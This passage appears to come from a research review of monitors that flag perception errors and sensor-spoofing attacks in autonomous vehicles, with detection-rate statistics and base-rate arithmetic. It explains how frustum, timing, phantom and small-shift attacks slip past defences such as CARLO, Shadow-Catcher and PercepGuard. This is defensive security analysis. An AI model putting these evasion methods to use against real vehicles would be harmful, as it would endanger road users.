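TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one scan, so the earlier scans helped slightly. CenterPoint's own confidence predicted errors worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. A missed object may have no confidence score, and scans with errors tend to contain more objects, so the highest score in them is often high.

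The false alarm rates show how far TRIM is from working as an alarm by itself. The last column follows from the number of scans with and without errors:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

An alarm on every scan would be correct 15% of the time, so TRIM adds very little at a detection rate of 95%. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as a supplement to other evidence that needs little computation. The small network takes 0.16 milliseconds per scan, not counting the time to collect and summarise the activations. A vehicle could use the network's output to slow down slightly, or to put less trust in agreement between camera and LiDAR.

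The label also makes it hard to know what TRIM has learned. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 1%, it makes at least one error in 5% of scans with five objects and in 26% of scans with 30. A monitor could therefore beat chance just by estimating how crowded the street is. The researchers did not compare TRIM with a simple count of detected objects, which would have tested this explanation. TRIM also cannot indicate which object is missing, so the planner would not have a location for it.

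*LFA* (2026), a similar monitor for camera detectors, also counts any missed object as an error. Earlier monitors of this kind predicted a frame's mean average precision, which can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian.

Activations can also look normal when a detector misses a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by adding information from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data. Such a model may recognise a person in an unusual pose or costume that the detector has not learned. This does not help if glare has erased the person from the image.

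## Attacks that leave the sensors in agreement

Fusion is the usual defence against an attacker who feeds a sensor false data. According to Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, designers assume that a second sensor will contradict a false object in the first, so the system will reject it. The argument has three premises:

- The attacker can reach only one sensor.
- False data in that sensor disagree with the data from the others.
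- The monitor measures that disagreement.

All three hold fairly well for simple LiDAR spoofing, in which the attacker ignores the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues found that such spoofing generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models they tested. They think the fourth, EPNET, was vulnerable because it reports so many false objects even without an attack. Nearly 40% of its detections on unattacked KITTI data were false.

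### A false car in line with a real one

The frustum attack, introduced by Hallyburton and colleagues, alters only the LiDAR data but keeps it consistent with the camera image. It exploits the fact that a single camera can't determine distance. For example, a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right falls on the same pixel as a point 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. An object's frustum is the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects into the object's box in the image. False LiDAR points inside a real car's frustum line up with the car in the image, whatever their distance. A fusion algorithm may therefore match the car's image to the false points and report the car at the wrong distance.

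The attack affected all eight perception systems in the study, three that use only LiDAR and five that combine it with a camera. Hallyburton and colleagues used KITTI data to simulate over 75 million attacks on seven of the systems. Nearly every car between 15 and 60 metres away was vulnerable, though one system, FCN, resisted better between 40 and 60 metres. A car counted as vulnerable if at least one of the many variants they tried produced a false object, so these figures overstate how often a single attempt would work. The evidence for the eighth system, Baidu Apollo, is one simulated scene in which the vehicle braked hard for an object that did not exist.

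A false object also has to survive tracking. Trackers forecast where each object should be and reject detections that are too far from the forecast. Hallyburton and colleagues used a standard test,

$$g = z^\top Q^{-1} z,$$

where $z$ is the difference between the detected and forecast positions and $Q$ describes how much they normally differ. The tracker rejects a detection if $g$ exceeds a threshold. In one case study, it accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds, then predicted a collision in just over a second. In another, five false detections in one second made the car ahead seem to accelerate away, which would lead adaptive cruise control to speed up towards it. The test checks only whether a movement is plausible, and the attacker had chosen plausible movements.

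### Monitors tested against the frustum attack

Hallyburton and colleagues then tested existing defences, each on a sample of nearly 25,000 frustum attacks. Between 92.3% and 100% of the attacks passed CARLO, which rejects a car if too much laser light seems to travel through it. The real car blocks most of the light that would otherwise pass through the false one, so the false car looks solid.

Shadow-Catcher, which checks for an empty area behind each object, did somewhat better at stopping attacks but rejected most real objects as well:

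| Perception system | Attacks that passed CARLO | Attacks that passed Shadow-Catcher | Real objects that Shadow-Catcher rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| FPN | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNET | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

A false object behind a real car lies in the car's shadow, so the area behind the false object is already empty. The last column is more damaging, because with every system in the table, Shadow-Catcher rejected a larger share of real objects than of attacks. An alarm was therefore slight evidence that the object was real. This is partly because Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild Shadow-Catcher without its source code, and most of their false objects were beyond the 10-metre range that its inventors had set.

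The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time against SVF, a detector that gives each LiDAR point an extra confidence score based on the view from the front. They succeeded because false points in a frustum fit that view.

Hallyburton and colleagues argued that LIFE would miss the frustum attack, but did not measure its performance. They based the argument on LIFE's design and on the limitation that Liu and Park had acknowledged. The argument is strong for object matching, which ignores distance, but weaker for the corresponding points, because stereo cameras measure distance. Hallyburton and colleagues reply that the false points lie in sparse regions where LIFE makes no comparison, which is plausible but would need a test.

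An attacker can also use CARLO to hide a real car by adding false points that make the car look transparent, so that CARLO rejects it. In simulations, this worked on more than 40% of cars 50 metres away. If a monitor deletes the objects it finds suspicious, a false alarm can therefore cause the vehicle to miss a real object.

### Real objects that mislead the software

A single physical object can mislead both sensors, which contradicts the assumption that an attacker reaches only one. In 2021, researchers 3D-printed objects shaped so that systems fusing camera and LiDAR data failed to detect them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several object types and fusion algorithms. In simulation, a vehicle running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

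Both sensors work correctly in this attack. The camera records a real surface and the LiDAR measures its true distance, so their depths should agree when compared pixel by pixel. If each sensor has its own detector and both miss the object, the two lists of detected objects also agree. A method that checks for any solid obstacle, recognised or not, might still find the object, because it returns laser points and casts a shadow. Hallyburton and colleagues note that designing such an object requires access to the vehicle's perception model or a very similar one, whereas the frustum attack requires no knowledge of the model.

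An attack can also cause an error too small for a monitor to notice. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, used ordinary objects near a parked car to disturb the box that a LiDAR detector draws around it. The detector still classifies it as a car and misplaces it by no more than about a metre, but the changes in its detected position look like movement. The prediction software then forecasts that the parked car will pull out, and the autonomous vehicle brakes, accelerates or changes lane to avoid it.

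PercepGuard, which checks whether an object moves the way its class should, flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack makes a parked car appear to move roughly as a car would, so its apparent movement still matches its class.

Lou and colleagues did better with a check on the car's heading, which often swung abruptly during the attack. A car can turn only while it is moving, and its wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$ limit how sharply. In a time $\Delta t$ at speed $v$, its heading can change by at most

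$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}.$$

With a wheelbase of 2.5 metres and a maximum steering angle of 1 radian, a car can turn by at most about 36 degrees while travelling one metre. The check flags a scene if the heading changes by more than the limit in at least two frames. It caught 178 of the 400 attacked scenes (44.5%). Replacing the suspicious positions and headings with forecasts reduced the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 40% to 25%.

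Another defence reduced it further, to 18%, by running the perception network five times on each scan with random parts switched off. This disrupts an attack tuned to one exact version of the network, but it takes several times as much computation. Lou and colleagues give no false alarm rate for the heading check, and headings also jump in ordinary traffic when a detector confuses the front of a distant car with its back.

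All these results are for a vehicle that uses only LiDAR for perception. Lou and colleagues suggest extending the attack to fusion but did not test this. A camera detector might place the parked car correctly, but a one-metre shift is within the normal disagreement between many sensors. The disparity comparison described earlier, for instance, would accept a one-metre depth error at 20 metres.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

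Cameras and LiDARs record at different rates, so fusion software has to pair each image with a scan from about the same time. It relies on the time that each sensor attaches to its data. If $t_C$ and $t_L$ are the reported times of an image and a scan, the software accepts the pair when

$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed tolerance. The quantity that matters is $|u_C - u_L|$, the gap between the times at which the sensors actually captured the data. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, showed how much harm an attacker can do by making the two gaps differ. Each image and scan is genuine, and the reported times agree, but the fused scene combines two different moments. *STA* (2026) uses the same pair of gaps to study driving policies trained by reinforcement learning.

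At ten scans a second, a LiDAR scan that is one frame late shows an oncoming car where it was 0.1 seconds ago. If the car and the vehicle are approaching each other at 72 km/h, the error is 2 metres. This delay cut the average precision of MVXNet, a fusion model, from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars on KITTI. The model still detected many of the cars, but it placed their boxes closer to the cars' earlier positions, and average precision counts a badly placed box as an error. A late camera image made almost no difference, because the model takes positions mainly from the LiDAR.

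Tracking suffered more from camera delays. A camera stream that was three frames late cut one tracker's accuracy score for cars by 73%.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that PercepGuard cannot detect old LiDAR scans because the objects in them still move plausibly, but they did not run PercepGuard to confirm this. Comparing camera and LiDAR positions is more likely to detect old scans, at least when objects are moving fast. In a traffic jam, little moves in a tenth of a second, so the comparison would find no difference, but the delay would also do little harm.

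Their own detector learns to convert images and scans into comparable lists of numbers. It measures how similar three successive images are to three successive scans, and a classifier trained only on normal data judges whether the pattern looks unusual:

| Delay | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Random delays are harder to detect because some pairs still match by chance. Shahriar and colleagues warn that the detector may not generalise to unfamiliar driving conditions or to attacks that adapt to it.

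Delaying both sensors equally is a more basic problem for any detector that compares them, because their data still match but show a scene that has already changed. When both streams were one frame late, average precision for cars fell from 88.8 to 9.6 in BEVFusion, another fusion model. Detecting the delay requires a reference outside the two streams. Shahriar and colleagues propose cryptographically signed timestamps, several independent clocks, and comparison with the vehicle's motion sensors, but tested none of these.

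### The same false object in two sensors

The most direct way to defeat a comparison of two sensors is to put the same false object into the data from both. Khan and Hasan simulated this in 400 KITTI scenes by adding a car or pedestrian to the image and corresponding points to the LiDAR scan. The perception software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars, with an average confidence score of 0.75, and 83% for pedestrians, with an average of 0.56.

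These numbers are weaker evidence about fusion than they seem, because the detector was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues class as a LiDAR-only system. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the LiDAR points before detection, but they did not repeat the test with the false LiDAR points alone. A detector that finds real cars from their points would probably find realistic false cars with or without the image. Khan and Hasan also did not test a consistency monitor, so the 85.5% does not measure how often the attack would pass one.

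Regardless of the experiment, comparing two sensors cannot reveal an attack that makes both record the same object in the same place at the same time. A radar or another camera might contradict them if the attacker has not fooled it too.

### Scoring and tracking each sensor separately

One defence against the frustum attack is to keep the evidence from each sensor separate for longer before combining it. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who uses malicious code or hardware inside the LiDAR to alter its measurements before they reach the vehicle's computer. They proposed two defences and tested both against several attacks.

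The simpler defence, the data-asymmetry monitor, changes how the tracker keeps score. A tracker usually gives each object a score,

$$L = \ln\frac{P_T}{P_F},$$

where $P_T$ is the probability that the object is real and $P_F$ the probability that it is false. The score rises when a sensor detects the object near its expected position. When a sensor with detection probability $P_D$ fails to detect it, the score changes by $\ln(1-P_D)$, which is negative.

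If the camera normally detects 90% of cars, each missed detection lowers the combined score by 2.3. If a false car in the LiDAR data adds 3.0 per frame, the combined score still rises by 0.7 per frame. Starting from even odds, it reaches 7 after ten frames, which corresponds to a 99.9% probability that the car is real, although the camera has never detected it. The monitor also keeps a score for each sensor. After those ten frames, the LiDAR score would be 30 and the camera score −23, a gap of 53 that would exceed any sensible threshold.

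This works for a car that only the LiDAR detects. But in a frustum attack, the camera still detects the real car in the same direction, so both scores rise.

The other defence, track-to-track fusion, adds the missing distance by using a neural network to estimate each object's 3D position from a single camera image. It tracks objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data, then compares the tracks. If an attacker has moved a car in the LiDAR data, its LiDAR track should no longer match its camera track.

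Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues tested the designs on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The table gives the share of scenes in which an attack made the software see danger that was not there, with KITTI first. In a reverse replay, the LiDAR data run backwards, and in a frustum translation, a real car moves along the line of sight:

| Design | False object | Reverse replay | Frustum translation |
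|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion | 56%, 36% | 44%, 23% | 60%, 57% |
| With data-asymmetry monitor | 25%, 22% | 17%, 14% | 35%, 41% |
| Track-to-track fusion | 3%, 2% | 14%, 2% | 0%, 1% |

Track-to-track fusion was clearly the better defence against these attacks. However, its rate of safety-critical incidents was 14% for reverse replay on KITTI, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the rate was under 5% for every attack.

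The 0% for frustum translation leaves out missed objects. The safety measure counted only safe scenes that the software classified as unsafe, so it would not count an attack that hid the car ahead. When the sensors disagree, both defences treat the object as false and remove it. If the attacker has moved a real car, that car may disappear from the output too. On KITTI, the attack added 0.28 missed tracks per frame with ordinary fusion, 0.53 with the monitor and 0.41 with track-to-track fusion.

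An attacker who knows about track-to-track fusion might also use smaller shifts. DORN, the single-image network mentioned earlier, has a 9% error, which is 3.6 metres at 40 metres. A tracker would have to tolerate errors of that size, so it would also miss some attacks. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues used fixed attack settings with little tuning and did not adapt them to the defences.

### Range from a second viewpoint

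A second viewpoint, which stereo cameras provide on the vehicle itself, can replace this single-image estimate with a measurement. With KITTI's cameras, the disparity comparison described earlier would detect an attack that shifted a car's apparent distance from 20 metres to 30, but not one that shifted it from 50 to 80. Cars that far away were among the most vulnerable to the frustum attack.

A frustum attack may use few points, so the software would also have to compare distances object by object. No published rate shows how well this works against the attack.

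Other vehicles provide viewpoints that are much farther apart. Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare one vehicle's LiDAR scan with a neighbour's. From the neighbour's scan, the software works out the area $U_B$ that is either occupied by an obstacle or hidden behind one. If $O_A$ is the area covered by an obstacle's points in the vehicle's own scan, a real obstacle that both vehicles can view should satisfy

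$$O_A \subseteq U_B.$$

If part of $O_A$ lies outside $U_B$, the neighbour's laser light has travelled through a place where the obstacle should be, and the software identifies the obstacle as false. This check could reveal a frustum attack, because two cars in different places view the target along different lines. It would help less if the neighbour were following in the same lane with almost the same view, or if another obstacle blocked the neighbour's view of the false one.

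In the CARLA simulator, the method correctly classified four two-vehicle scenes: one without an attack, one with a false obstacle, and two in which false points hid a pedestrian. These results show that the procedure works as designed, but four scenes are too few to establish a detection rate.

The method assumes that at most one attack is taking place and that the neighbour's data are unmodified. The vehicle treats an area as unsafe only if both scans allow for an obstacle there, so a neighbour that falsely reported an empty road could cause it to miss a real obstacle. Zhang's doctoral thesis uses at least three cars, so one false report need not decide the result, but often fewer than three cars will be able to see the same object.

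### How practical the attacks are

Most of these attacks are easier to simulate than to carry out. Hallyburton and colleagues described five traffic situations that would suit a frustum attack, considered three technically feasible at the time, and demonstrated two. The spoofer and the victim were both stationary, but a serious crash would normally require a moving victim. Keeping a laser aimed at a moving sensor was still an unsolved engineering problem, although other researchers had made progress on it.

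Khan and Hasan's attack would be even harder to carry out physically, because two separate signals would have to reach two moving sensors within the same fraction of a second and line up in space, despite sunlight and vibration. Khan and Hasan altered only stored data and left the physical test to future work.

An attacker working from inside the vehicle's systems does not have to aim anything at the sensors. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated timing attacks on a bench with automotive network hardware. In a driving simulator, old LiDAR data made the vehicle collide head-on with a truck in one scene and brake for a car that had already passed in another. They did not test a real vehicle, where varying network delays would make the timing harder to control. The attacker would also need access to the vehicle's internal network and detailed knowledge of its sensors. Putting malicious code inside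 a LiDAR also requires access, either during manufacture or maintenance or through a software update.

The small-shift attack has the best physical evidence. Lou and colleagues drove a test car past a parked one at 5 and 10 km/h, and the attack changed the planned path by more than a metre in 18 of 20 runs. They fed the recorded data to the driving software afterwards, so the car did not brake or swerve. The effect fades once the vehicle passes a particular point. Planning the attack requires detailed knowledge of the vehicle's software, but the attack needs no laser and no access to the vehicle.

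## What a detection rate measures

Published detection rates for the monitors described so far run from under 50% to 100%. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the monitors because studies usually differ in what they count as one case, which errors they include, how they set the threshold and how much freedom they give the attacker.

### Pixels, objects, frames, attacks and drives

In the disparity comparison by Zhang and colleagues, up to about 20% of the compared pixels can disagree in a normal scene without causing an alarm. Their published rates count whole sets of sensor data, each recorded at one moment, so a pixel error rate would not show how often the monitor interrupts a drive.

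Hau and colleagues counted objects. Shadow-Catcher, their monitor, wrongly flagged 6.9% of real ones. A scene usually contains several objects, and if a monitor flags each real object with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ objects is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The 600 test scenes contained 2,202 real objects with shadows, or about 3.7 per scene. The 6.9% rate per object therefore becomes about 23% per scene. On a street with ten objects, it would be 51%.

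Detection rates do not grow in this way, because an attacked test scene usually contains only one fake. 3D-TC2, which compares detected objects with a forecast, caught over 98% of fake cars in a per-object count by You and colleagues. Cho and colleagues list almost the same rate for attacked frames, but they also found false alarms in about 20% of normal frames, where each real object is another chance for a mistake.

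Attacks last longer than one frame, so the share of attacked frames a monitor detects can differ from the share of attacks it detects. If all attacks are equally long, a monitor that flags half the frames of every attack detects 50% of attacked frames, as does one that flags every frame of half the attacks, but the second monitor misses half the attacks entirely.

Passengers would care most about the rate per drive. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% per frame would produce 1.8 false alarms on average in a half-hour drive at ten frames a second, which contains 18,000 frames. If frames were independent, 83% of such drives would have at least one false alarm.

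The names of the measures can also be misleading. You et al. report a detection rate above 98% for fake cars and a recall of 91%. Recall is normally another name for the detection rate, so the two figures must measure different things.

### Measures that need no threshold

Raising or lowering the threshold changes both rates, so researchers often plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC, the measure used to compare scores in earlier sections. Shadow-Catcher's AUROC was 0.94 for cars, 0.95 for pedestrians and 0.96 for cyclists.

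The AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%, although a vehicle could tolerate only the lowest. Two hypothetical monitors, A and B, can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.95 even though only B would be useful in a car. Monitor A detects nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 5%, and then detects every error. Monitor B detects 90% of errors with no false alarms, and its detection rate then rises linearly to 100% as its false alarm rate rises to 100%.

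A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the detection rate. Precision falls when errors are rare, so the area under this curve depends on how common errors are in the test. A monitor that raises alarms at random gets an area equal to the share of cases with an error. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.924 in the driving simulator, but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.32. Failures followed a small share of the windows, so a modest false alarm rate produced more false alarms than correct ones.

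The precision-recall curve is the better measure of detection when errors are rare, but only if they are as rare in the test as on the road. In tests of attacks, errors are almost always more common than on the road.

### Published rates side by side

The table gives the main detection rates and the conditions under which they were measured. A dash means that Jakobsen and colleagues, who report LIFE's results, do not give the item.

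| Monitor | Unit counted | Data | Error tested | Source of threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity comparison, LiDAR and two cameras | One set of sensor data | KITTI | Large false block or light spot | Chosen share of normal scores | 99.46% to 99.91% | 0% to 5%, by design |
| SelfOracle, variational autoencoder | Window of 30 frames | Simulator | Driving failure in altered weather | Curve fitted to normal errors | 77.0% | 11.9% |
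| LIFE | – | LiDAR and stereo images | Spoofed LiDAR | – | 97% | – |
| CARLO | Detected car | KITTI | Fake car nearby | Scores of real and fake cars | About 95% | Precision of 99.5% given instead |
| Shadow-Catcher | Object | KITTI | Fake object 5 to 8 m ahead | Test scenes | 94% | 6.9% |
| 3D-TC2 | Object; frame for false alarms | nuScenes | Fake car in one scan | Majority of map cells | Over 98% | About 20% |
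| ADoPT | Frame | nuScenes | Fake car in one scan, up to 200 points | Both rates in tests | 97.2% | 4.5% |
| PercepGuard | Tracked object | BDD100K | Car labelled as a person, attack not adaptive | Most likely class | 99.6% to 100% | 5% |
| TRIM | Scan | nuScenes | Missed road user, no attack | Chosen detection rate | 90% | 64.2% |

ADoPT's 4.5% is a percentage of frames, while Shadow-Catcher's 6.9% is a percentage of objects. Converted to scenes, Shadow-Catcher's figure would be about five times as high as ADoPT's. That comparison is still imperfect because the figures come from two datasets whose LiDARs have different numbers of beams.

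TRIM has a far lower detection rate than the others, but it also has the hardest task. It has to detect ordinary misses that leave no physical contradiction in the data, whereas a fake car in front of a visible road contradicts its surroundings. A low detection rate on a hard and common error may be more useful than a high rate on an easy one.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the zero in the top row by setting the threshold at the highest of the normal scores, so new normal frames can still cause false alarms. If 1,000 normal scores and one new score come from the same distribution, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the highest, so the new score has a 1/1,001 chance of exceeding the threshold. At ten frames a second, that is about 36 false alarms an hour, even if the road is exactly like the test data.

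Testing several monitors on the same frames avoids most of these problems. Cho and colleagues did this when they ran CARLO and 3D-TC2 alongside ADoPT, but they tuned ADoPT separately for each type of attack, which probably favoured it.

### The arithmetic of rare events

At ten frames a second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour. A false alarm rate of 1% therefore means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Whether anyone should believe an alarm depends on how often real errors occur. If $d$ is the detection rate, $f$ the false alarm rate and $q$ the share of frames under attack, Bayes' rule gives

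$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,q}{d\,q+f\,(1-q)}.$$

Nobody knows how often attackers will target autonomous vehicles, so the frequencies below are assumptions. The monitor detects 99% of attacked frames and has a false alarm rate of 1%:

| Setting | Frames under attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, half of it attacked | 50% | 99% |
| One two-second attack an hour | 0.056% | 5.2% |
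| One two-second attack every 1,000 hours | 0.000056% | 0.0055% |

About 99 of every 100 alarms from this monitor are real in the test, but only about one in 18,000 is real at the error frequency in the last row. For half of the alarms to be real at that frequency, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one in 1.8 million frames, or one every 50 hours.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below one in 1.8 million would take about 150 hours of recordings with no false alarms, while all of nuScenes is about five and a half hours long.

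Ordinary perception errors are far more common than attacks, so alarms about them are more likely to be correct. In the test of TRIM, the LiDAR detector missed a road user in 15% of scans. At that error rate, about 95% of alarms from a monitor with the rates assumed above would be correct. The low precision in the last row is therefore a problem for attack detection in particular, and a monitor that also catches faults and missed objects is more likely to earn trust.

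### Three alarms in a row

A monitor can reduce false alarms by acting only after several alarms in a row. If frames were independent, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise three false alarms in a row with a probability of $0.01^3$, or one in a million. It would then act on a false alarm about once every 28 hours instead of 360 times an hour.

Requiring three alarms in a row before responding seems to have only a small disadvantage. With a detection rate of 90% per frame, the first three frames of an attack would all cause alarms in 73% of cases, and a two-second attack would almost certainly cause three in a row at some point. The earliest response would come 0.2 seconds later than if a single alarm were enough.

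But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so they tend to produce the same mistakes. If Shadow-Catcher rejects a real pedestrian because of a van behind them, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, when both are still there.

If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 360 false alarms an hour form about 36 episodes, which last ten frames on average. Each episode has an 81% ($0.9^2$) chance of reaching a third frame, so waiting for three alarms in a row removes only about seven of the 36. The remaining 29 an hour are roughly 800 times as many as the calculation for independent frames predicts. Engineers could show this persistence by reporting the number of false alarm episodes per hour and their lengths, instead of a rate per frame.

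The rule also conflicts with monitors that look for sudden appearances. The fake objects in 3D-TC2's tests lasted only one scan, so none could have caused three alarms in a row. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT detects them, so that a longer attack can't give a fake object a history. This only works if the software acts on the first alarm.

Delayed detection is easier to justify for attacks that must last to do harm. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and concluded that tracking and similar software correct many brief errors, so an attacker often has to repeat an error over several frames. The delay is acceptable only if the alarm still comes before the repeated errors affect the vehicle.

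### Shadow-Catcher in a second laboratory

Few researchers have rebuilt someone else's monitor and tested it under different conditions. Hallyburton and colleagues did so with CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and SVF. CARLO and SVF stopped most simple spoofing close to the vehicle, as their inventors had reported. Shadow-Catcher did clearly worse than in its original paper, even before Hallyburton and colleagues tried their own frustum attack on it.

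The original evaluation had advantages that a car would not have. Hau and colleagues took the boxes around real objects from KITTI's labels and supplied the fake object's box. A detector's boxes are less exact, which makes the predicted shadows less exact. Hau and colleagues also tried several definitions of the shadow region, including heights from 0.1 to 0.6 metres above the ground, and chose a height of 0.2 metres and an anomaly threshold of 0.2 because these gave the best results on the test scenes. The 94% and 6.9% are the rates for those settings on the same 600 scenes.

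Choosing settings on test data always favours the monitor, but here the effect may be fairly small, since two settings leave limited room to fit thousands of objects by chance. The exact boxes probably matter more. If $T$ points lie inside the predicted shadow and point $i$ has weight $w_i$, Shadow-Catcher's score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i w_i-w_{\min}^2}{1-w_{\min}^2}.$$

The weight is 1 for a point directly behind the object on the shadow's centre line, and falls to $w_{\min}^2$ at the far corners. Because the formula takes an average, the score depends on where the points lie and very little on how many there are. One stray point directly behind the object, in an otherwise empty shadow, gives the maximum score of 1, which is five times the threshold. A slightly misplaced box could bring such a point into the shadow.

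The rebuilt Shadow-Catcher rejected 64.4% to 96.9% of real objects when given bounding boxes from four fusion systems. That is 9 to 14 times the original false alarm rate.

Another weakness of these figures, besides the missing source code, is that Hallyburton and colleagues measured the rejections during frustum attacks. These attacks placed false points 5 to 16 metres behind real cars, where the cars' shadows should be. The attacks may therefore have caused some of the rejections, so the range from 64.4% to 96.9% is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

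Even the original false alarm rate of 6.9% was too high for a car. With 3.7 objects per scene and ten scans a second, a detector with that rate wrongly flags a real object about 2.5 times a second. The reproduction exaggerates this problem, perhaps greatly.

### Threat models and samples of driving

A detection rate measures how often a monitor detects a particular set of attacks. To apply that rate elsewhere, researchers have to assume that a real attacker would use a similar number of points at similar distances and have similar knowledge.

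A detection rate can change quickly when one of these assumptions fails, as it did for CARLO. CARLO greatly reduced the success of attacks that placed fake cars 5 to 8 metres away. When Hallyburton and colleagues moved the fakes to 30 metres, the attacks succeeded about as often as without CARLO, and with 200 false points CARLO was little better than guessing at telling real cars from fakes. An attacker could start a fake car far away and move it closer, so that the vehicle would already be tracking it before CARLO became effective.

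An attacker can also keep trying. If a monitor detects 97% of attempts, the rate reported for LIFE against spoofed LiDAR, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 23 attempts passes is just over 50%. Alarms might expose an attacker who kept targeting one vehicle, but not one who rehearsed on a copy of the monitor. If attempts at a certain position always pass, the attacker can use that position every time, and the average detection rate over all positions no longer predicts the attacker's success.

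Adaptive attacks test for this, but a threat model may grant the attacker knowledge that the experiment does not use. You et al. assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the object detector and of 3D-TC2. Such an attacker would have good reason to introduce a fake object gradually, but the study's one-scan tests did not allow this. When Man et al. adapted their attack to PercepGuard, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to as low as 42.4% for the largest patch.

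The attacks may also be unrealistic. The false blocks and light spots used by Zhang and colleagues were large, and their monitor missed many smaller ones. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks and found real-world tests in only 15. Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on detection or localization, only four of which had been tested against sensor fusion. If fusion would already have stopped an attack, detecting it counts toward the monitor's detection rate but may not make the vehicle safer.

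Without an attacker, the detection rate depends on what driving the researchers recorded. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of missed pedestrians in clear weather and 60% in fog. Its overall rate would correctly be reported as about 93% if 5% of the misses in the test occurred in fog, and as 77.5% if half did.

Engineers can address this problem by reporting detection rates separately for conditions such as fog, night and crowded streets, then weighting each rate by how often the vehicle will drive in that condition. The result still leaves out conditions that nobody recorded. The weighting also doesn't work for attacks, because an attacker can choose the conditions.

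### From an alarm to a safer vehicle

A monitor can have excellent detection rates and still prevent no collisions if its alarms come too late or the vehicle responds badly. It can also miss errors that would have done no harm. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Baidu Apollo smooths the paths of objects and may not forecast the motion of slow ones. An attack that makes a parked car appear to pull out might therefore have no effect on Apollo.

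Their own demonstration on nuScenes shows the opposite risk. They relabeled a nearby car as a motorcycle for five frames, or half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started a new track, which was too short for the software to forecast where the car would go. The planner needed that forecast, but five wrong frames would barely affect a detection rate measured over thousands of frames.

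Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, measured such effects on automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. They altered the object list in a driving simulator and recorded how the car responded. In 720 normal runs, they observed no collisions in the main traffic scenarios. On the highway, removing the car ahead from the list for more than 0.4 seconds led to a collision in 27.3% of runs. When that car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds later than normal.

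False obstacles caused emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. In 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds, which would leave the vehicle behind little time to react.

The controller made emergency stops in 6.1% of the normal runs, which is puzzling. It makes an emergency stop when a collision is less than 1.2 seconds away, but the shortest time to collision Ganiuly and colleagues observed was 1.6 seconds. The controller's estimates may have differed from the true values, but the exact percentages still deserve some caution.

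If a monitor deletes suspicious objects, a false alarm can make it remove a real car from the list for half a second, which is the same error that led to collisions in the simulator.

Ganiuly and colleagues also tested responses that do not require the software to decide which objects are real. Waiting until an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false emergency stops by 63.7%. This is far less than the calculation for independent frames would suggest, though the figure partly depends on how long the researchers chose to make the false obstacles last. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles by 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

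Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced collisions with the vanishing car from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, and increased travel time by 6.8%. A monitor's alarm could trigger the same slowdown, which is a mild reaction to a false alarm and still helps if the alarm is real.

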